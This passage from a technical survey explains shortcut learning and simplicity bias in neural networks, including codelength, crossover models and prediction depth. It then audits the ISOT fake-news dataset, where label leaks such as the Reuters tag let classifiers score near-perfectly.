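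In a plain-language summary of the work, Lovering and colleagues also report the correlation between relative codelength and average test score, which ranges from 0.57 for T5 to 0.83 for RoBERTa. The correlation was 0.14 for a recurrent network that started with only pretrained word vectors. That network could learn only 11 of the 20 intended features even when no shortcut competed with them.

These correlations are less certain than they look, because the 20 datasets use only three grammatical constructions. Even if we treat the datasets as independent, the 95% interval for BERT runs from roughly −0.6 to −0.9. Much of BERT's result comes from the shortcut's codelength alone, which had a correlation of −0.71 with the share of contradicting examples needed. For T5 that correlation was only −0.27, so the comparison between the features mattered more.

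The way Lovering and colleagues measured the intended feature may also have helped. They trained a classifier to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut, which is almost exactly what a model has to learn from contradicting examples. They point out that they have not shown cause and effect, which would require making a feature easier or harder to extract and checking whether the model's reliance on it changes.

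A similar pattern appears in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behaviour by rewarding its outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt had the intended feature and negative text otherwise. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the shortcut was the word "review" beside the rating.

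In the task with the easiest intended feature, GPT-2 learned that feature without any contradicting prompts. Three harder tasks needed 1%, 5% and 50% contradicting prompts before the model earned high rewards on prompts with only the shortcut. The 50% figure is hard to interpret because the reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply in that task, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to always write negative text. That policy would earn a high reward on every shortcut-only prompt without using the intended feature.

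### Feature strength

Comparing features in pairs can also produce a ranking. Suppose a language model learns to separate Spanish text containing code from English text without code, and is then given Spanish prose to classify. Its answer shows whether it learned to detect the language or the code, and the log-odds of that answer measure how strongly it favored one over the other. Feature strength is a number assigned to each feature so that the difference between two features' strengths matches these log-odds, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the result of a game.

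Early results with small language models suggest that such a ranking exists. Strengths fitted to several hundred pairs of text features predicted which feature a classifier would use in over 90% of held-out pairs. Features visible throughout a passage, such as its language, ranked near the top, and whether the passage contained lies ranked near the bottom. But the ranking depends on the learner. Strengths for fine-tuned models and for probes on the same model's activations had a rank correlation of only about 0.6.

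### Simple features against more predictive ones

In most of these comparisons, both features predict the training labels perfectly or almost perfectly. A stronger test of the simplicity bias is whether a classifier will use a simple feature even when a harder one predicts the label better.

Hermann and Lampinen, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), ran this test with 32-bit inputs. Half of the bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer could read, and the other half carried a hard one, which required an exclusive-or. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the network relied on it more. This preference for easy features can therefore reduce accuracy even on held-out data from the same source.

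Another experiment used images of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network's activations encoded colour almost perfectly. They encoded shape less well, and in some layers worse than before training. When shape and texture were both predictive, the activations encoded shape better than texture. This order matched how well a linear probe could decode each feature from the network before any training. Probing an untrained network takes little compute and can therefore help guess which features it will use, at least for simple images like these.

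Shah and colleagues report more extreme cases in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They call a feature simpler if a classifier using it needs fewer straight pieces in its decision boundary. According to Paren's summary in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), they found that networks can rely entirely on the simplest feature, that this can hurt generalisation even when that feature is less predictive, and that common remedies such as combining several networks help little.

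Hermann and colleagues used synthetic datasets in which availability and predictivity vary separately, which allows a more precise comparison. Relying partly on a less predictive feature is reasonable when it adds information, so they compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

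The intended feature matched the label 90% of the time. A shortcut matched the label only 85% of the time but was 64 times as large in the input, and the networks were clearly biased towards it. The bias grew with the number of layers and was small in networks without nonlinear units. The researchers found the same effect in images where the colour of a square was the intended feature and the colour of a circle was the shortcut. When the circle was four times as large as the square, ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle's colour, even though it was less predictive.

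They also analysed a simplified two-layer network mathematically. If *a* is a feature's size in the input and *μ* is the distance of each class mean from the boundary in standard deviations, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *aμ*. A feature with 90% predictivity has *μ* = 1.28 and one with 80% has *μ* = 0.84, so the less predictive feature should dominate once it is more than about 1.5 times as large as the other.

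The result depends on several approximations, including very little variation within each class. The proof that linear networks have no such bias seems weaker than it sounds, because the sensitivity measure ignores the overall scale of the output. In the linear case, only that scale changes when a feature grows, so the measure would be zero however predictive the features were. The experiments are better evidence that linear networks are less biased.

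Their most useful test for real datasets used Waterbirds, a collection of images of land and water birds placed on land or water backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much further than the best classifier's would have. The researchers then enlarged the birds, deleted patches of background or removed its colour, and each change improved accuracy on those birds. These edits changed how available the background was without changing how predictive it was, so they provide the causal evidence that Lovering and colleagues lacked.

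### How training favours the easier feature

One explanation is that gradient descent, the usual training method, learns some features faster than others. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* analyses this with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network the kernel stays almost constant during training. With a squared-error loss, the network's error then splits into components that shrink independently:

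remaining error = initial error × e^(−*ηλt*)

Here *η* is the learning rate, *t* is the training time and *λ* is the component's eigenvalue, which sets how fast the component is learned. If the shortcut's eigenvalue is ten times the intended feature's, the intended feature's component still has 63% of its error left when the shortcut's has 1%. For linear networks, the paper proves that features shared by large groups of examples have larger eigenvalues. In a small nonlinear network trained on Waterbirds, the components with the largest eigenvalues responded mainly to the background.

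Speed alone doesn't explain why a classifier still relies on the shortcut after long training, since every component's error eventually shrinks to nothing. The paper therefore also calculates how much weight a fully trained linear network gives each feature. If the features point in perpendicular directions, the size of the weight is

*w* = *πm* / (*σ*² + *πm*²)

where *π* is the share of examples in the feature's group, *m* is the feature's size and *σ*² is the average variance within groups. With *m* and *σ*² both equal to 1, a group with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 5% gets 0.05. If the variance falls to 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.98, so the small group's feature counts almost as much. In this model, the shortcut's lasting advantage requires both unequal groups and variation within them.

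Some researchers had attributed shortcuts to training's tendency to keep pushing the decision boundary away from examples the classifier already labels correctly. The paper shows that a classifier can still rely mainly on the shortcut when a penalty limits this tendency, so the tendency can't be the only cause.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, derive how quickly each feature's influence grows in the first training steps of a two-layer network. For the cow photographs, the 1,600 training images include about 800 cows, 760 of them on grass, and about 40 camels on grass. The ratio of the grass's influence to that of the cow's body is approximately

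(760 − 40) × (size of grass)² / (800 × (size of body)²)

If both features are equally large in the input, the ratio is 0.9. If the grass is three times as large, the ratio is 8.1, so the grass quickly comes to dominate the output.

They also prove a limit on how much the intended feature contributes to the output slightly later in training. For most examples, the contribution is small if the shortcut is much less noisy, relative to its size, than the intended feature. If the shortcut has a tenth of the intended feature's relative noise, the limit is about 0.14, where the labels are −1 and 1. The proof covers one moment early in training, so the network could still learn the intended feature later. In an experiment with coloured digits, the output of a small convolutional network depended almost entirely on colour for the first two passes through the data.

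### Prediction depth

If networks learn easy features first and in their early layers, we should be able to spot some shortcuts during training. *Beyond Distribution Shift* does this with prediction depth, a measure from earlier work. To compute it for an image, we record the network's activations at every layer. At each layer, we then give the image the most common label among the training images with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this label no longer changes. An image that the network can classify from a patch of colour might have a depth of 1, while one that requires recognising an object's shape might have a depth of 7.

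The paper tests whether shortcuts are harmful only when they are easier than the intended feature. It stacks two images, each of which predicts the label perfectly, and treats the top one as the shortcut. It trains a ResNet-18 on the pairs, then blanks out the top image and measures accuracy using the bottom one. The numbers in brackets are the average prediction depths of the separate datasets.

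| Shortcut (top image) | Intended feature (bottom image) | Accuracy with the top blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

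With both images present, accuracy on held-out data was at least 98.9% for every pair, so the ordinary test score did not show whether the network relied on the shortcut. When the shortcut was harder than the intended feature, the network hardly used it. When the shortcut was easier, accuracy without it fell to about chance in two cases. In the third, where the difference in depth was only 1.1 layers, accuracy without the shortcut varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.

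The researchers trained a 121-layer network to detect a collapsed lung in NIH chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so many positive scans show one. The network's AUC was 0.94 when the positive patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not. After the first pass through the data, the distribution of prediction depths had peaks at layers 4 and 40, and heatmaps suggested that the early layers were responding to drains and other irrelevant marks.

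A peak at an early layer shows only that some images are easy for the network. The researchers were suspicious because the diagnosis is hard even for radiologists, and they needed the heatmaps to see which feature was responsible. The same peak would be harmless on a task with an easy intended feature. Depth, like availability, depends on the network.

### The crossover between two features

These experiments show that the easier feature often wins, but they don't say how much easier it has to be, or how the answer depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a model that does. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. For each candidate rule, the total cost in bits is

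total cost = rule cost + *N* × excess loss

Rule cost is defined as before, and *N* is the number of training examples. The excess loss is the average number of bits per label beyond what the best possible predictor would need. An ideal learner chooses the rule with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to learn and has an excess loss of 0.30 bits per label, about the same as that of a grass detector that is right 95% of the time. The intended feature takes 700 bits to learn but has an excess loss of 0.05 bits per label.

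| Training examples | Total cost of the shortcut | Total cost of the intended feature | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 bits | 725 bits | Shortcut |
| 1,000 | 400 bits | 750 bits | Shortcut |
| 2,400 | 820 bits | 820 bits | Tie |
| 10,000 | 3,100 bits | 1,200 bits | Intended feature |

The tie comes where the extra cost of learning the intended feature equals what its better predictions save:

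*N* = (700 − 100) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 2,400

The ideal learner uses the shortcut until the number of examples exceeds this threshold, then switches to the intended feature. The switch comes later when the two rules differ more in complexity, and earlier when they differ more in excess loss. Complexity alone is therefore not enough to predict which feature a classifier will use.

The same arithmetic may explain why Hermann and Lampinen's network used the easy feature, even though it was less predictive. A feature that matches the label 90% of the time leaves about 0.25 bits less loss per label than one that matches it 80% of the time. With 256 training examples, using the hard feature instead of the easy one would have saved only about 65 bits. If learning the hard feature, an exclusive-or, takes more bits than that, the model predicts that the network will use the easy one.

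It also fits the results on contradicting examples, which work by raising the shortcut's excess loss. In a training set of 2,000 built like those of Lovering and colleagues, the best classifier that uses only the shortcut has a total loss of about 21 bits if 0.1% of the examples contradict it, 142 bits if 1% do, and 752 bits if 10% do. So if the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and takes 100 bits more to learn than the shortcut, 1% is enough to favor the intended feature. If it takes 700 bits more, the share has to be close to 10%. The number of contradicting examples matters more than their share of the data. Twenty of them add 142 bits to the shortcut's total loss in a training set of 2,000, and 208 bits in one of 20,000.

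### Testing the predicted switch

Marty and colleagues tested the model on a version of Colored MNIST, where a network must classify handwritten digits by whether they are at least 5. Each image has up to three useful features: the digit's shape, its colour, and a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels. To measure the complexity of the rule for one feature, they shuffled the others so that only that feature predicted the label, then computed an online codelength. They also included partly learned versions of each rule, which are simpler but predict less well.

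In the first experiment, a digit's shape determined its label, and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. The model predicted that a network would use colour with few training examples and shape with many. To test this, the researchers trained networks on datasets of different sizes, then shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. The observed switch was the training set size at which shuffling shape began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling colour.

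Across all the configurations the researchers tried, including a second experiment with watermarks, the predicted and observed sizes at which the network switched features had a correlation of 0.976, and the values were also close. When the researchers made colour less reliable, the network stopped using it sooner, as predicted. This is strong evidence for the model in this setting, because they measured each feature separately and the measurements still predicted what happened when the features appeared together.

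The setting is narrow, however. All the networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the researchers kept the task simple to save computation. Real networks also changed gradually, using some of both features around the predicted switch, whereas in the model a learner uses only one at a time. Researchers can rarely shuffle one feature of a real dataset independently of the rest. A program can easily recolour a digit, but it is much harder to give a cow the body of a camel without changing anything else in the photograph.

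### When more data doesn't help

If the shortcut predicts the label as well as the intended feature does, the denominator in the crossover formula is zero, so there is no crossover and the simpler rule keeps its advantage however many examples there are. In the stacked images from *Beyond Distribution Shift*, both features predicted the label perfectly, so collecting more pairs of the same kind should not have helped. A shortcut that is only slightly worse than the intended feature can still take very many examples to overcome. If the shortcut's excess loss in the worked example were 0.06 instead of 0.30, the switch would take 60,000 examples instead of 2,400.

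More data can also make a classifier less reliable. In their second experiment, Marty and colleagues added noise to the labels, so that the digit's shape matched them only 85% of the time. The images came from two equally large groups with opposite links between colour and label, so colour alone couldn't predict the label. But each image's watermark identified its group, and a network could work out the label from the group and the colour together. To do this, it had to memorise 50 watermark patterns for each group.

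The network relied mainly on the digit's shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but with more data it switched to a rule based on the watermark and colour, which would fail on images from a new group. Larger sets of watermarks delayed the switch. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a classifier from complicated but unreliable features. It would be hard to know how much to limit the data without already knowing what those features are.

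This result limits the claim in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that shortcuts do harm only when they are easier than the intended feature. The watermark rule was harder than the digit but still did harm, because it predicted the training labels better. In the stacked images, the intended feature already predicted the labels perfectly, so a harder shortcut could not improve on it. Real labels contain mistakes and ambiguous cases, which give a complicated shortcut more room to improve on the intended feature.

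Pretraining can change which feature is simpler. In the worked example, if a pretrained network already contains most of what it needs to recognise cows, the intended feature might take 200 bits instead of 700, and the switch would come at 400 examples. Marty and colleagues suggest this as a reason pretraining helps, though they did not test it. It should help only if it narrows the gap in bits between the two rules. If pretraining also shortens the grass rule by the same number of bits, the switch comes at the same point as before. Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet also relied on the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

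### Learners with a different bias

The crossover model describes an ideal learner that always finds the optimal rule. A real network may run out of training time before finding it, as Paren shows with parity features. To compute a parity feature, a network has to learn which input bits matter, about half of them, and whether the number of ones among those bits is odd or even. Longer input strings make the feature harder to learn, and flipping some of the labels makes it less predictive.

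Paren compared a transformer with a fully connected network. The transformer handled noisy labels better but struggled to learn complex features, even when they were highly predictive and data was plentiful. The fully connected network kept improving on complex features as the data grew. This suggests that transformers have a stronger simplicity bias, but the two networks differed in more than architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and Paren trained it with a different learning rate and extra measures against overfitting.

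With a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could also make the transformer less accurate. In one comparison, a transformer trained on 240,000 examples did worse than one trained on 8,000, although it was larger and had twice as many steps. Its accuracy on the training data was also low, so the cause was slow learning, not overfitting. The effect shrank, but did not disappear, when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data. So even when a dataset is large enough to favor the intended feature, a network may not learn it in the time available.

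Researchers can also change the simplicity bias directly. According to Paren, Teney and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this bias depends on components such as the activation function, the nonlinear step each unit applies to its input. In 2025 they used specialised activation functions to build networks that favour complex functions instead. A large gap in complexity between features, measured on a standard network, could therefore lead to the wrong prediction about which feature one of these specialised networks will use.

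## Auditing a fake news dataset with near-perfect scores

Shuffling one feature at a time is rarely possible in real text, but we can usually hide part of each input and train a classifier on the rest. If this partial-input baseline scores well without the part that defines the task, the dataset contains a shortcut. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) combines this test with several others to audit a collection of news articles where fake news detectors routinely score above 98%. The audit is easy to repeat because all the experiments with linear models take about twelve minutes on one processor.

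### Hypothesis-only baselines

The best-known partial-input baselines use only the hypotheses from SNLI and similar datasets. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs in the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on genres that were in the training data and 52.3% on genres that weren't, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Words such as "nobody" were associated with contradiction, as was "cat", probably because many of the premises describe dogs.

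In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and scored 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a model that saw both sentences was 80.6%.

A high score shows that a cue exists, not that models given the whole input use it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. Gururangan and colleagues tested for this reliance by splitting the test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that these models rely heavily on the cues, which is plausible, but the second group may also be harder for a model that reads both sentences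 properly. A more direct test is to change the cue in an input without changing the correct answer, then check whether the model's answer changes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) uses edited examples for this purpose.

A low score from a classifier that reads only part of each input doesn't rule out cues that give away the label either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, chosen so that only the pair identified the label. A classifier that reads both sentences can then score 100% without understanding either, but the code words don't help one that reads a single sentence. Real data can contain similar cues. When Feng and colleagues also gave a hypothesis-only BERT model the last noun of each SNLI premise, its accuracy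 rose from 70.1% to 74.6%.

A low score can also mean that the task was too hard for the models of the time, as it was in one of Poliak and colleagues' datasets. Each hypothesis in that dataset repeats the whole premise with a pronoun filled in, so a model that sees only the hypothesis loses almost no information. The hypothesis-only model scored 50%, which is chance, and so did the best published model that saw both sentences.

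Datasets written by language models can have the same problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. A hypothesis-only BERT classifier scored between 86% and 96% on the hypotheses the models wrote, compared with 72% on those people had written.

### The news articles and the two scores

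Verma's corpus, known as ISOT, contains 21,417 real articles and 23,481 fake ones, mostly from 2016 and 2017. All the real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier is meant to learn whether an article is true, but the publisher predicts the label perfectly.

Verma mainly reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged articles that are fake) with recall (the share of fake articles that the classifier flags):

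F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and word pair, flagged 3,536 of the 3,580 fake articles in a random test set and wrongly flagged 24 real ones. Its precision was 0.993 and its recall 0.988, which gives an F1 of 0.9905. Calling every article fake would give an F1 of 0.63, which is a better baseline than zero.

F1 depends on the threshold, the score above which the classifier calls an article fake, while average precision depends only on how the classifier ranks the articles. The calculation sorts the articles from most to least suspicious, finds the share of fakes in the list down to and including each fake article, and averages those shares. For a list that runs fake, real, fake, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of fakes in the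 test set, as *Metrics reloaded* (2022) explains.

### Step 1: hide the article

Each article has a subject label. Verma trained a classifier on that label alone, and it scored an F1 of 1.000 because no subject appears in both classes. Real articles have the subjects "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake articles have one of six others, such as "politics" or "left-news".

People can miss this even when they look for it. *FakeSwarm* (2023) describes the same corpus and concludes that the subjects don't help separate fake from real news, because both classes cover politics and world events. The topics overlap, but no subject label appears in both classes, so a classifier can separate them using the label alone.

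Other fields can leak the label too. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the publication date alone and got a macro F1 of 87.7% on ISOT. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and random guessing gives about 50%. On Twitter16, a set of rumours, the first three digits of a post's ID gave 95.9%, because the ID encodes the posting time.

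A recent example is benchmarks for identifying which step caused an AI agent to fail at a task. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures in one benchmark. For the rest, the label usually marks the point where the agent gave up, so answering "the last step" every time is nearly always right.

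Leaving out the subject field fixes that leak, which never affected classifiers that read only the text. The perfect score is a warning about how the data was assembled and a reason to look for traces of the publisher in the text, but it isn't direct evidence about text classifiers.

### Step 2: remove the known leaks

The most obvious trace is the agency's name. "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Labeling every article without this tag as fake would give an F1 of about 0.996 on the full corpus.

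Duplicates are the other leak. The corpus contains 6,251 repeated texts, nearly all of them fake, and after a random split 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Verma removed each leak separately and then both together, each time training logistic regression, another linear classifier, on the titles and articles without the subject field.

| Text given to the classifier | F1 |
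|---|---|
| As published | 0.9935 |
| Without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Without the agency's name | 0.9886 |
| Without either | 0.9814 |

The gap to a perfect score nearly triples, from 0.0065 to 0.0186, but 0.98 is still far too high for a task that often requires checking facts outside the article. The tag alone could classify almost the whole corpus, yet deleting it lowered the score by half a point, so other features must carry much the same information. A classifier may therefore have been using a cue even if deleting it causes only a small drop.

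Verma also ran the whole procedure with shuffled labels. The AUC was 0.497, about what chance would give, so the high scores don't come from a programming error that reveals the test labels.

### Step 3: cut the training data and the vocabulary

With 135 labelled articles, logistic regression scored 0.680, little better than calling everything fake. With 543 it scored 0.933, and with all 27,177 it scored 0.981. This small-sample test needs only a few training runs and is a rough substitute for codelength.

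Verma argues that performance on tasks requiring genuine inference doesn't typically level off after a few hundred examples, which is reasonable for a classifier that starts with no knowledge of language. But performance on telling English from French would level off just as early, even without a shortcut.

If a short list of words carries the signal, deleting those words might repair the dataset. Verma tested this next by ranking the words by the size of their weights and removing the top ones from the vocabulary, along with every word pair that contained them.

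| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

The first words deleted included "said", "washington" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video", "featured" and "getty", which are typical of web pages with embedded media. Verma concludes that the shortcut is a whole style of writing, so deleting words can't remove it.

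A few dozen words are nearly enough for a classifier to pick up this signal. Thibault and colleagues got a macro F1 of 91.8% on ISOT from its 40 most frequent words. Removing a thousand words also does little harm, so "redundant" describes the signal better than Verma's word, "diffuse", which could suggest that a classifier needs many words.

An audit should therefore test both keeping only a few words and deleting a few, because the two tests measure different things. Proebsting and Poliak did only the first. With just ten words, accuracy was over 60% on each of the datasets written by language models, but on SNLI it was barely better than always guessing the most common label. This shows that the cues are more concentrated in the machine-written text, but not that deleting those ten words would remove them.

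### Step 4: split by topic

All the scores so far come from random splits, which put the same publishers and topics in the training and test sets. Verma next trained classifiers on Reuters' political news and three of the fake-news subjects, then tested them on Reuters' world news and the other three fake-news subjects. For the best linear classifier, F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067 and average precision from 0.9995 to 0.9475.

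The split also reduced the share of fake articles from 46% in the random test set to 12% in the topic test set. Recall fell only from 0.988 to 0.950, but precision fell from 0.993 to 0.701. To see how much of the drop in precision was due to the change in class mix, Verma kept all the fake articles and randomly drew enough real ones to bring the share of fakes back to 46%, leaving the threshold unchanged.

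The topic test set has about 1,310 fake articles and 9,710 real ones. The classifier caught about 1,250 of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 530 (5.5%) of the real articles. With only 1,530 real articles, the same rate would produce about 84 false alarms, and F1 would rise to about 0.943. Verma measured an average F1 of 0.9427 over 20 draws.

Verma therefore attributes most of the 18-point fall in F1 to the class mix and a badly placed threshold, but how much each factor accounts for depends on which change we make first. On the random split, the classifier flagged only 0.6% of real articles. If we keep the error rates from that split and change only the class mix, F1 barely falls.

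| Error rates from | F1 with 46% fake | F1 with 12% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.991 | 0.973 (calculated) |
| Topic split | 0.943 | 0.807 |

A split by date provides a check on the calculated value. When Verma trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, F1 was 0.977 even though only 11% of the test set was fake. A shortage of fake articles therefore lowers F1 only a little by itself. The large fall also requires a higher rate of false alarms among many real articles.

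Matching the mix still leaves a loss of 4.8 points, which could come from a misplaced threshold or a worse ranking. Using the new topics' labels to choose the best threshold raises F1 from 0.807 to 0.889 on the unmatched test set. That recovers less than half of the fall, and someone deploying the classifier wouldn't have those labels. Average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell, so the ranking did get worse.

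Average precision depends on the class mix, although Verma calls it immune. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) explains that the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, depends on how common the positive class is, while AUC does not. The mix alone explains little of the drop in average precision here, because the split by date had almost the same mix and an average precision of 0.9964. But the mix does affect the size of the drop. If both classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the same decline in ranking (AUC fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872) would lower average precision by only one or two points in a test set with 46% fakes.

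The topic split is also an easier test than it looks, because every real article in the test set still comes from Reuters and a classifier could do well by recognising the agency's style. Splitting by publisher would be stricter, but ISOT has only one publisher of real articles and doesn't record who published the fake ones. Twitter16 has a similar problem with events. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, point out that many near-identical posts about one event share a label, and propose keeping each event entirely in either the training set or the test set.

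### Step 5: change the model

Perhaps the linear classifier relied on style because it couldn't represent anything deeper. To test this, Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model with 66 million parameters, on the same articles and splits.

| Test | Linear classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, F1 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Random split, average precision | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
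| Topic split, F1 | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| Topic split, average precision | 0.948 | 0.871 |
| Topic split with matched classes, F1 | 0.943 | 0.689 |

DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier on the random split but much worse on new topics, where it lost 12.9 points of average precision compared with the linear classifier's 5.2. Its F1 of 0.259 on the new topics mostly reflects a useless threshold, which flagged nearly every fake article but also about 77% of the real ones. Matching the class proportions doesn't fix the threshold, so the matched F1 of 0.689 isn't a clean measure of how much worse the model became at ranking articles either. With the best threshold for the new topics, DistilBERT's F1 on the unmatched test set would have been 0.802.

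This was not visible during training. Developers usually choose between versions of a model by their scores on a validation set, a further set of held-out examples. Verma took the validation set from the training topics because labels for new topics wouldn't be available in practice. DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on it.

Verma concludes that added capacity helps a model exploit the shortcut more efficiently instead of avoiding it. DistilBERT's drop on new topics seems real, since its average precision over five runs with different random seeds had a mean of 0.861 and never exceeded 0.923. But capacity may not be the cause. Logistic regression lost 9.7 points, almost twice as many as the best linear classifier, although both are linear and used the same features. Logistic regression's average precision of 0.902 was also below DistilBERT's best run.

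Verma also gave the two kinds of model different text, removing punctuation and numbers for the linear classifiers but keeping them for DistilBERT. Verma argues that this extra information could only favour DistilBERT. However, it might have hurt DistilBERT on new topics, because punctuation and number formats are part of a publisher's style and could have made the shortcut easier to learn.

An earlier study, *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021), tested models directly on new publishers. It used NELA, a larger collection that labels each article by the reliability of its publisher, and compared a random split with one in which no publisher appears in both the training and test sets.

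| Classifier | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, new publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, titles only | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, titles only | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% |

RoBERTa, a larger pretrained model, also lost more accuracy than the linear model but remained more accurate. Its results with full articles had a standard deviation of 12 points between splits. Together, the two studies suggest that a stronger model's advantage on a random split overstates its advantage elsewhere, but they don't establish that the stronger model will be worse.

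Zhou and colleagues also tested a random split with the labels shuffled among publishers, so that "reliable" meant nothing and a model could score well only by recognising who had published an article. RoBERTa still reached 95.0%, 1.9 points below its score with the true labels. Like Verma, they found that time had little effect. Accuracy on articles from the following year showed no clear decline as the time gap grew, probably because publishers' styles change slowly.

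### Step 6: change the dataset

For the last test, Verma trained each model on all of ISOT and tested it on LIAR, a collection of short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. LIAR has six ratings, from "pants on fire" to "true", which Verma reduced to fake and real. The AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the best linear classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT. With 1,267 statements, a random ranking would usually score between about 0.47 and 0.53, so the models did slightly better than guessing. All of them were less accurate than calling every statement real, which is right 56% of the time.

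LIAR differs from ISOT in much more than its sources, so this test may not be as decisive as Verma says. LIAR statements average 18 words, while ISOT articles average 415. Each statement is also a single claim, usually by a politician, with no headline or surrounding reporting. A classifier that had learned some real sign of unreliable journalism, such as a failure to name sources, would have little to use in one sentence. Verma checked that every statement contains at least one word from the classifier's vocabulary, but that is a very weak requirement. Verma acknowledges the change in length and suggests repeating the test on a collection of full articles.

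LIAR is also hard for any text classifier. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017), which introduced the dataset, reports 27.0% accuracy at predicting its six ratings from text alone, compared with 20.8% for always choosing the most common rating. With two classes, the best model in *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) reached 62% after training on LIAR. Thibault and colleagues judged that more than a quarter of LIAR's statements may be impossible to check even with a web search, because they leave out details such as who is speaking. If training on LIAR gets a model only to 62%, a near-chance score on LIAR after training on ISOT is weak evidence about what the model learned from ISOT.

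A better argument for Verma's conclusion is the way the corpus was built. Every article labelled "real" comes from Reuters, and the corpus contains no false Reuters articles. A classifier that recognises Reuters would label every example the same way as one that recognises truth, so scores on a random split can't be used to distinguish them. Since the publisher's style takes only a few hundred articles to learn, a classifier will probably use it. Distinguishing the two would require true and false articles from the same publisher, and Verma suggests using articles that an outlet later corrected or retracted. NELA wouldn't be enough, because it also assigns its labels by publisher. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an accurate *Daily Mail* report that NELA labels unreliable.

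The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust scores on ISOT, and probably on other datasets that take each class from different publishers. But it covers only one dataset, so it can't show that easy datasets transfer worse than hard ones. Hard datasets can transfer poorly too. LIAR passes the keyword test that ISOT fails, since its 40 most frequent words predict the label no better than guessing. Yet in *VERITAS-NLI* (2024), four simple classifiers that scored about 60% on LIAR scored between 49% and 51% on another dataset.

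## Low-complexity benchmarks in network intrusion detection

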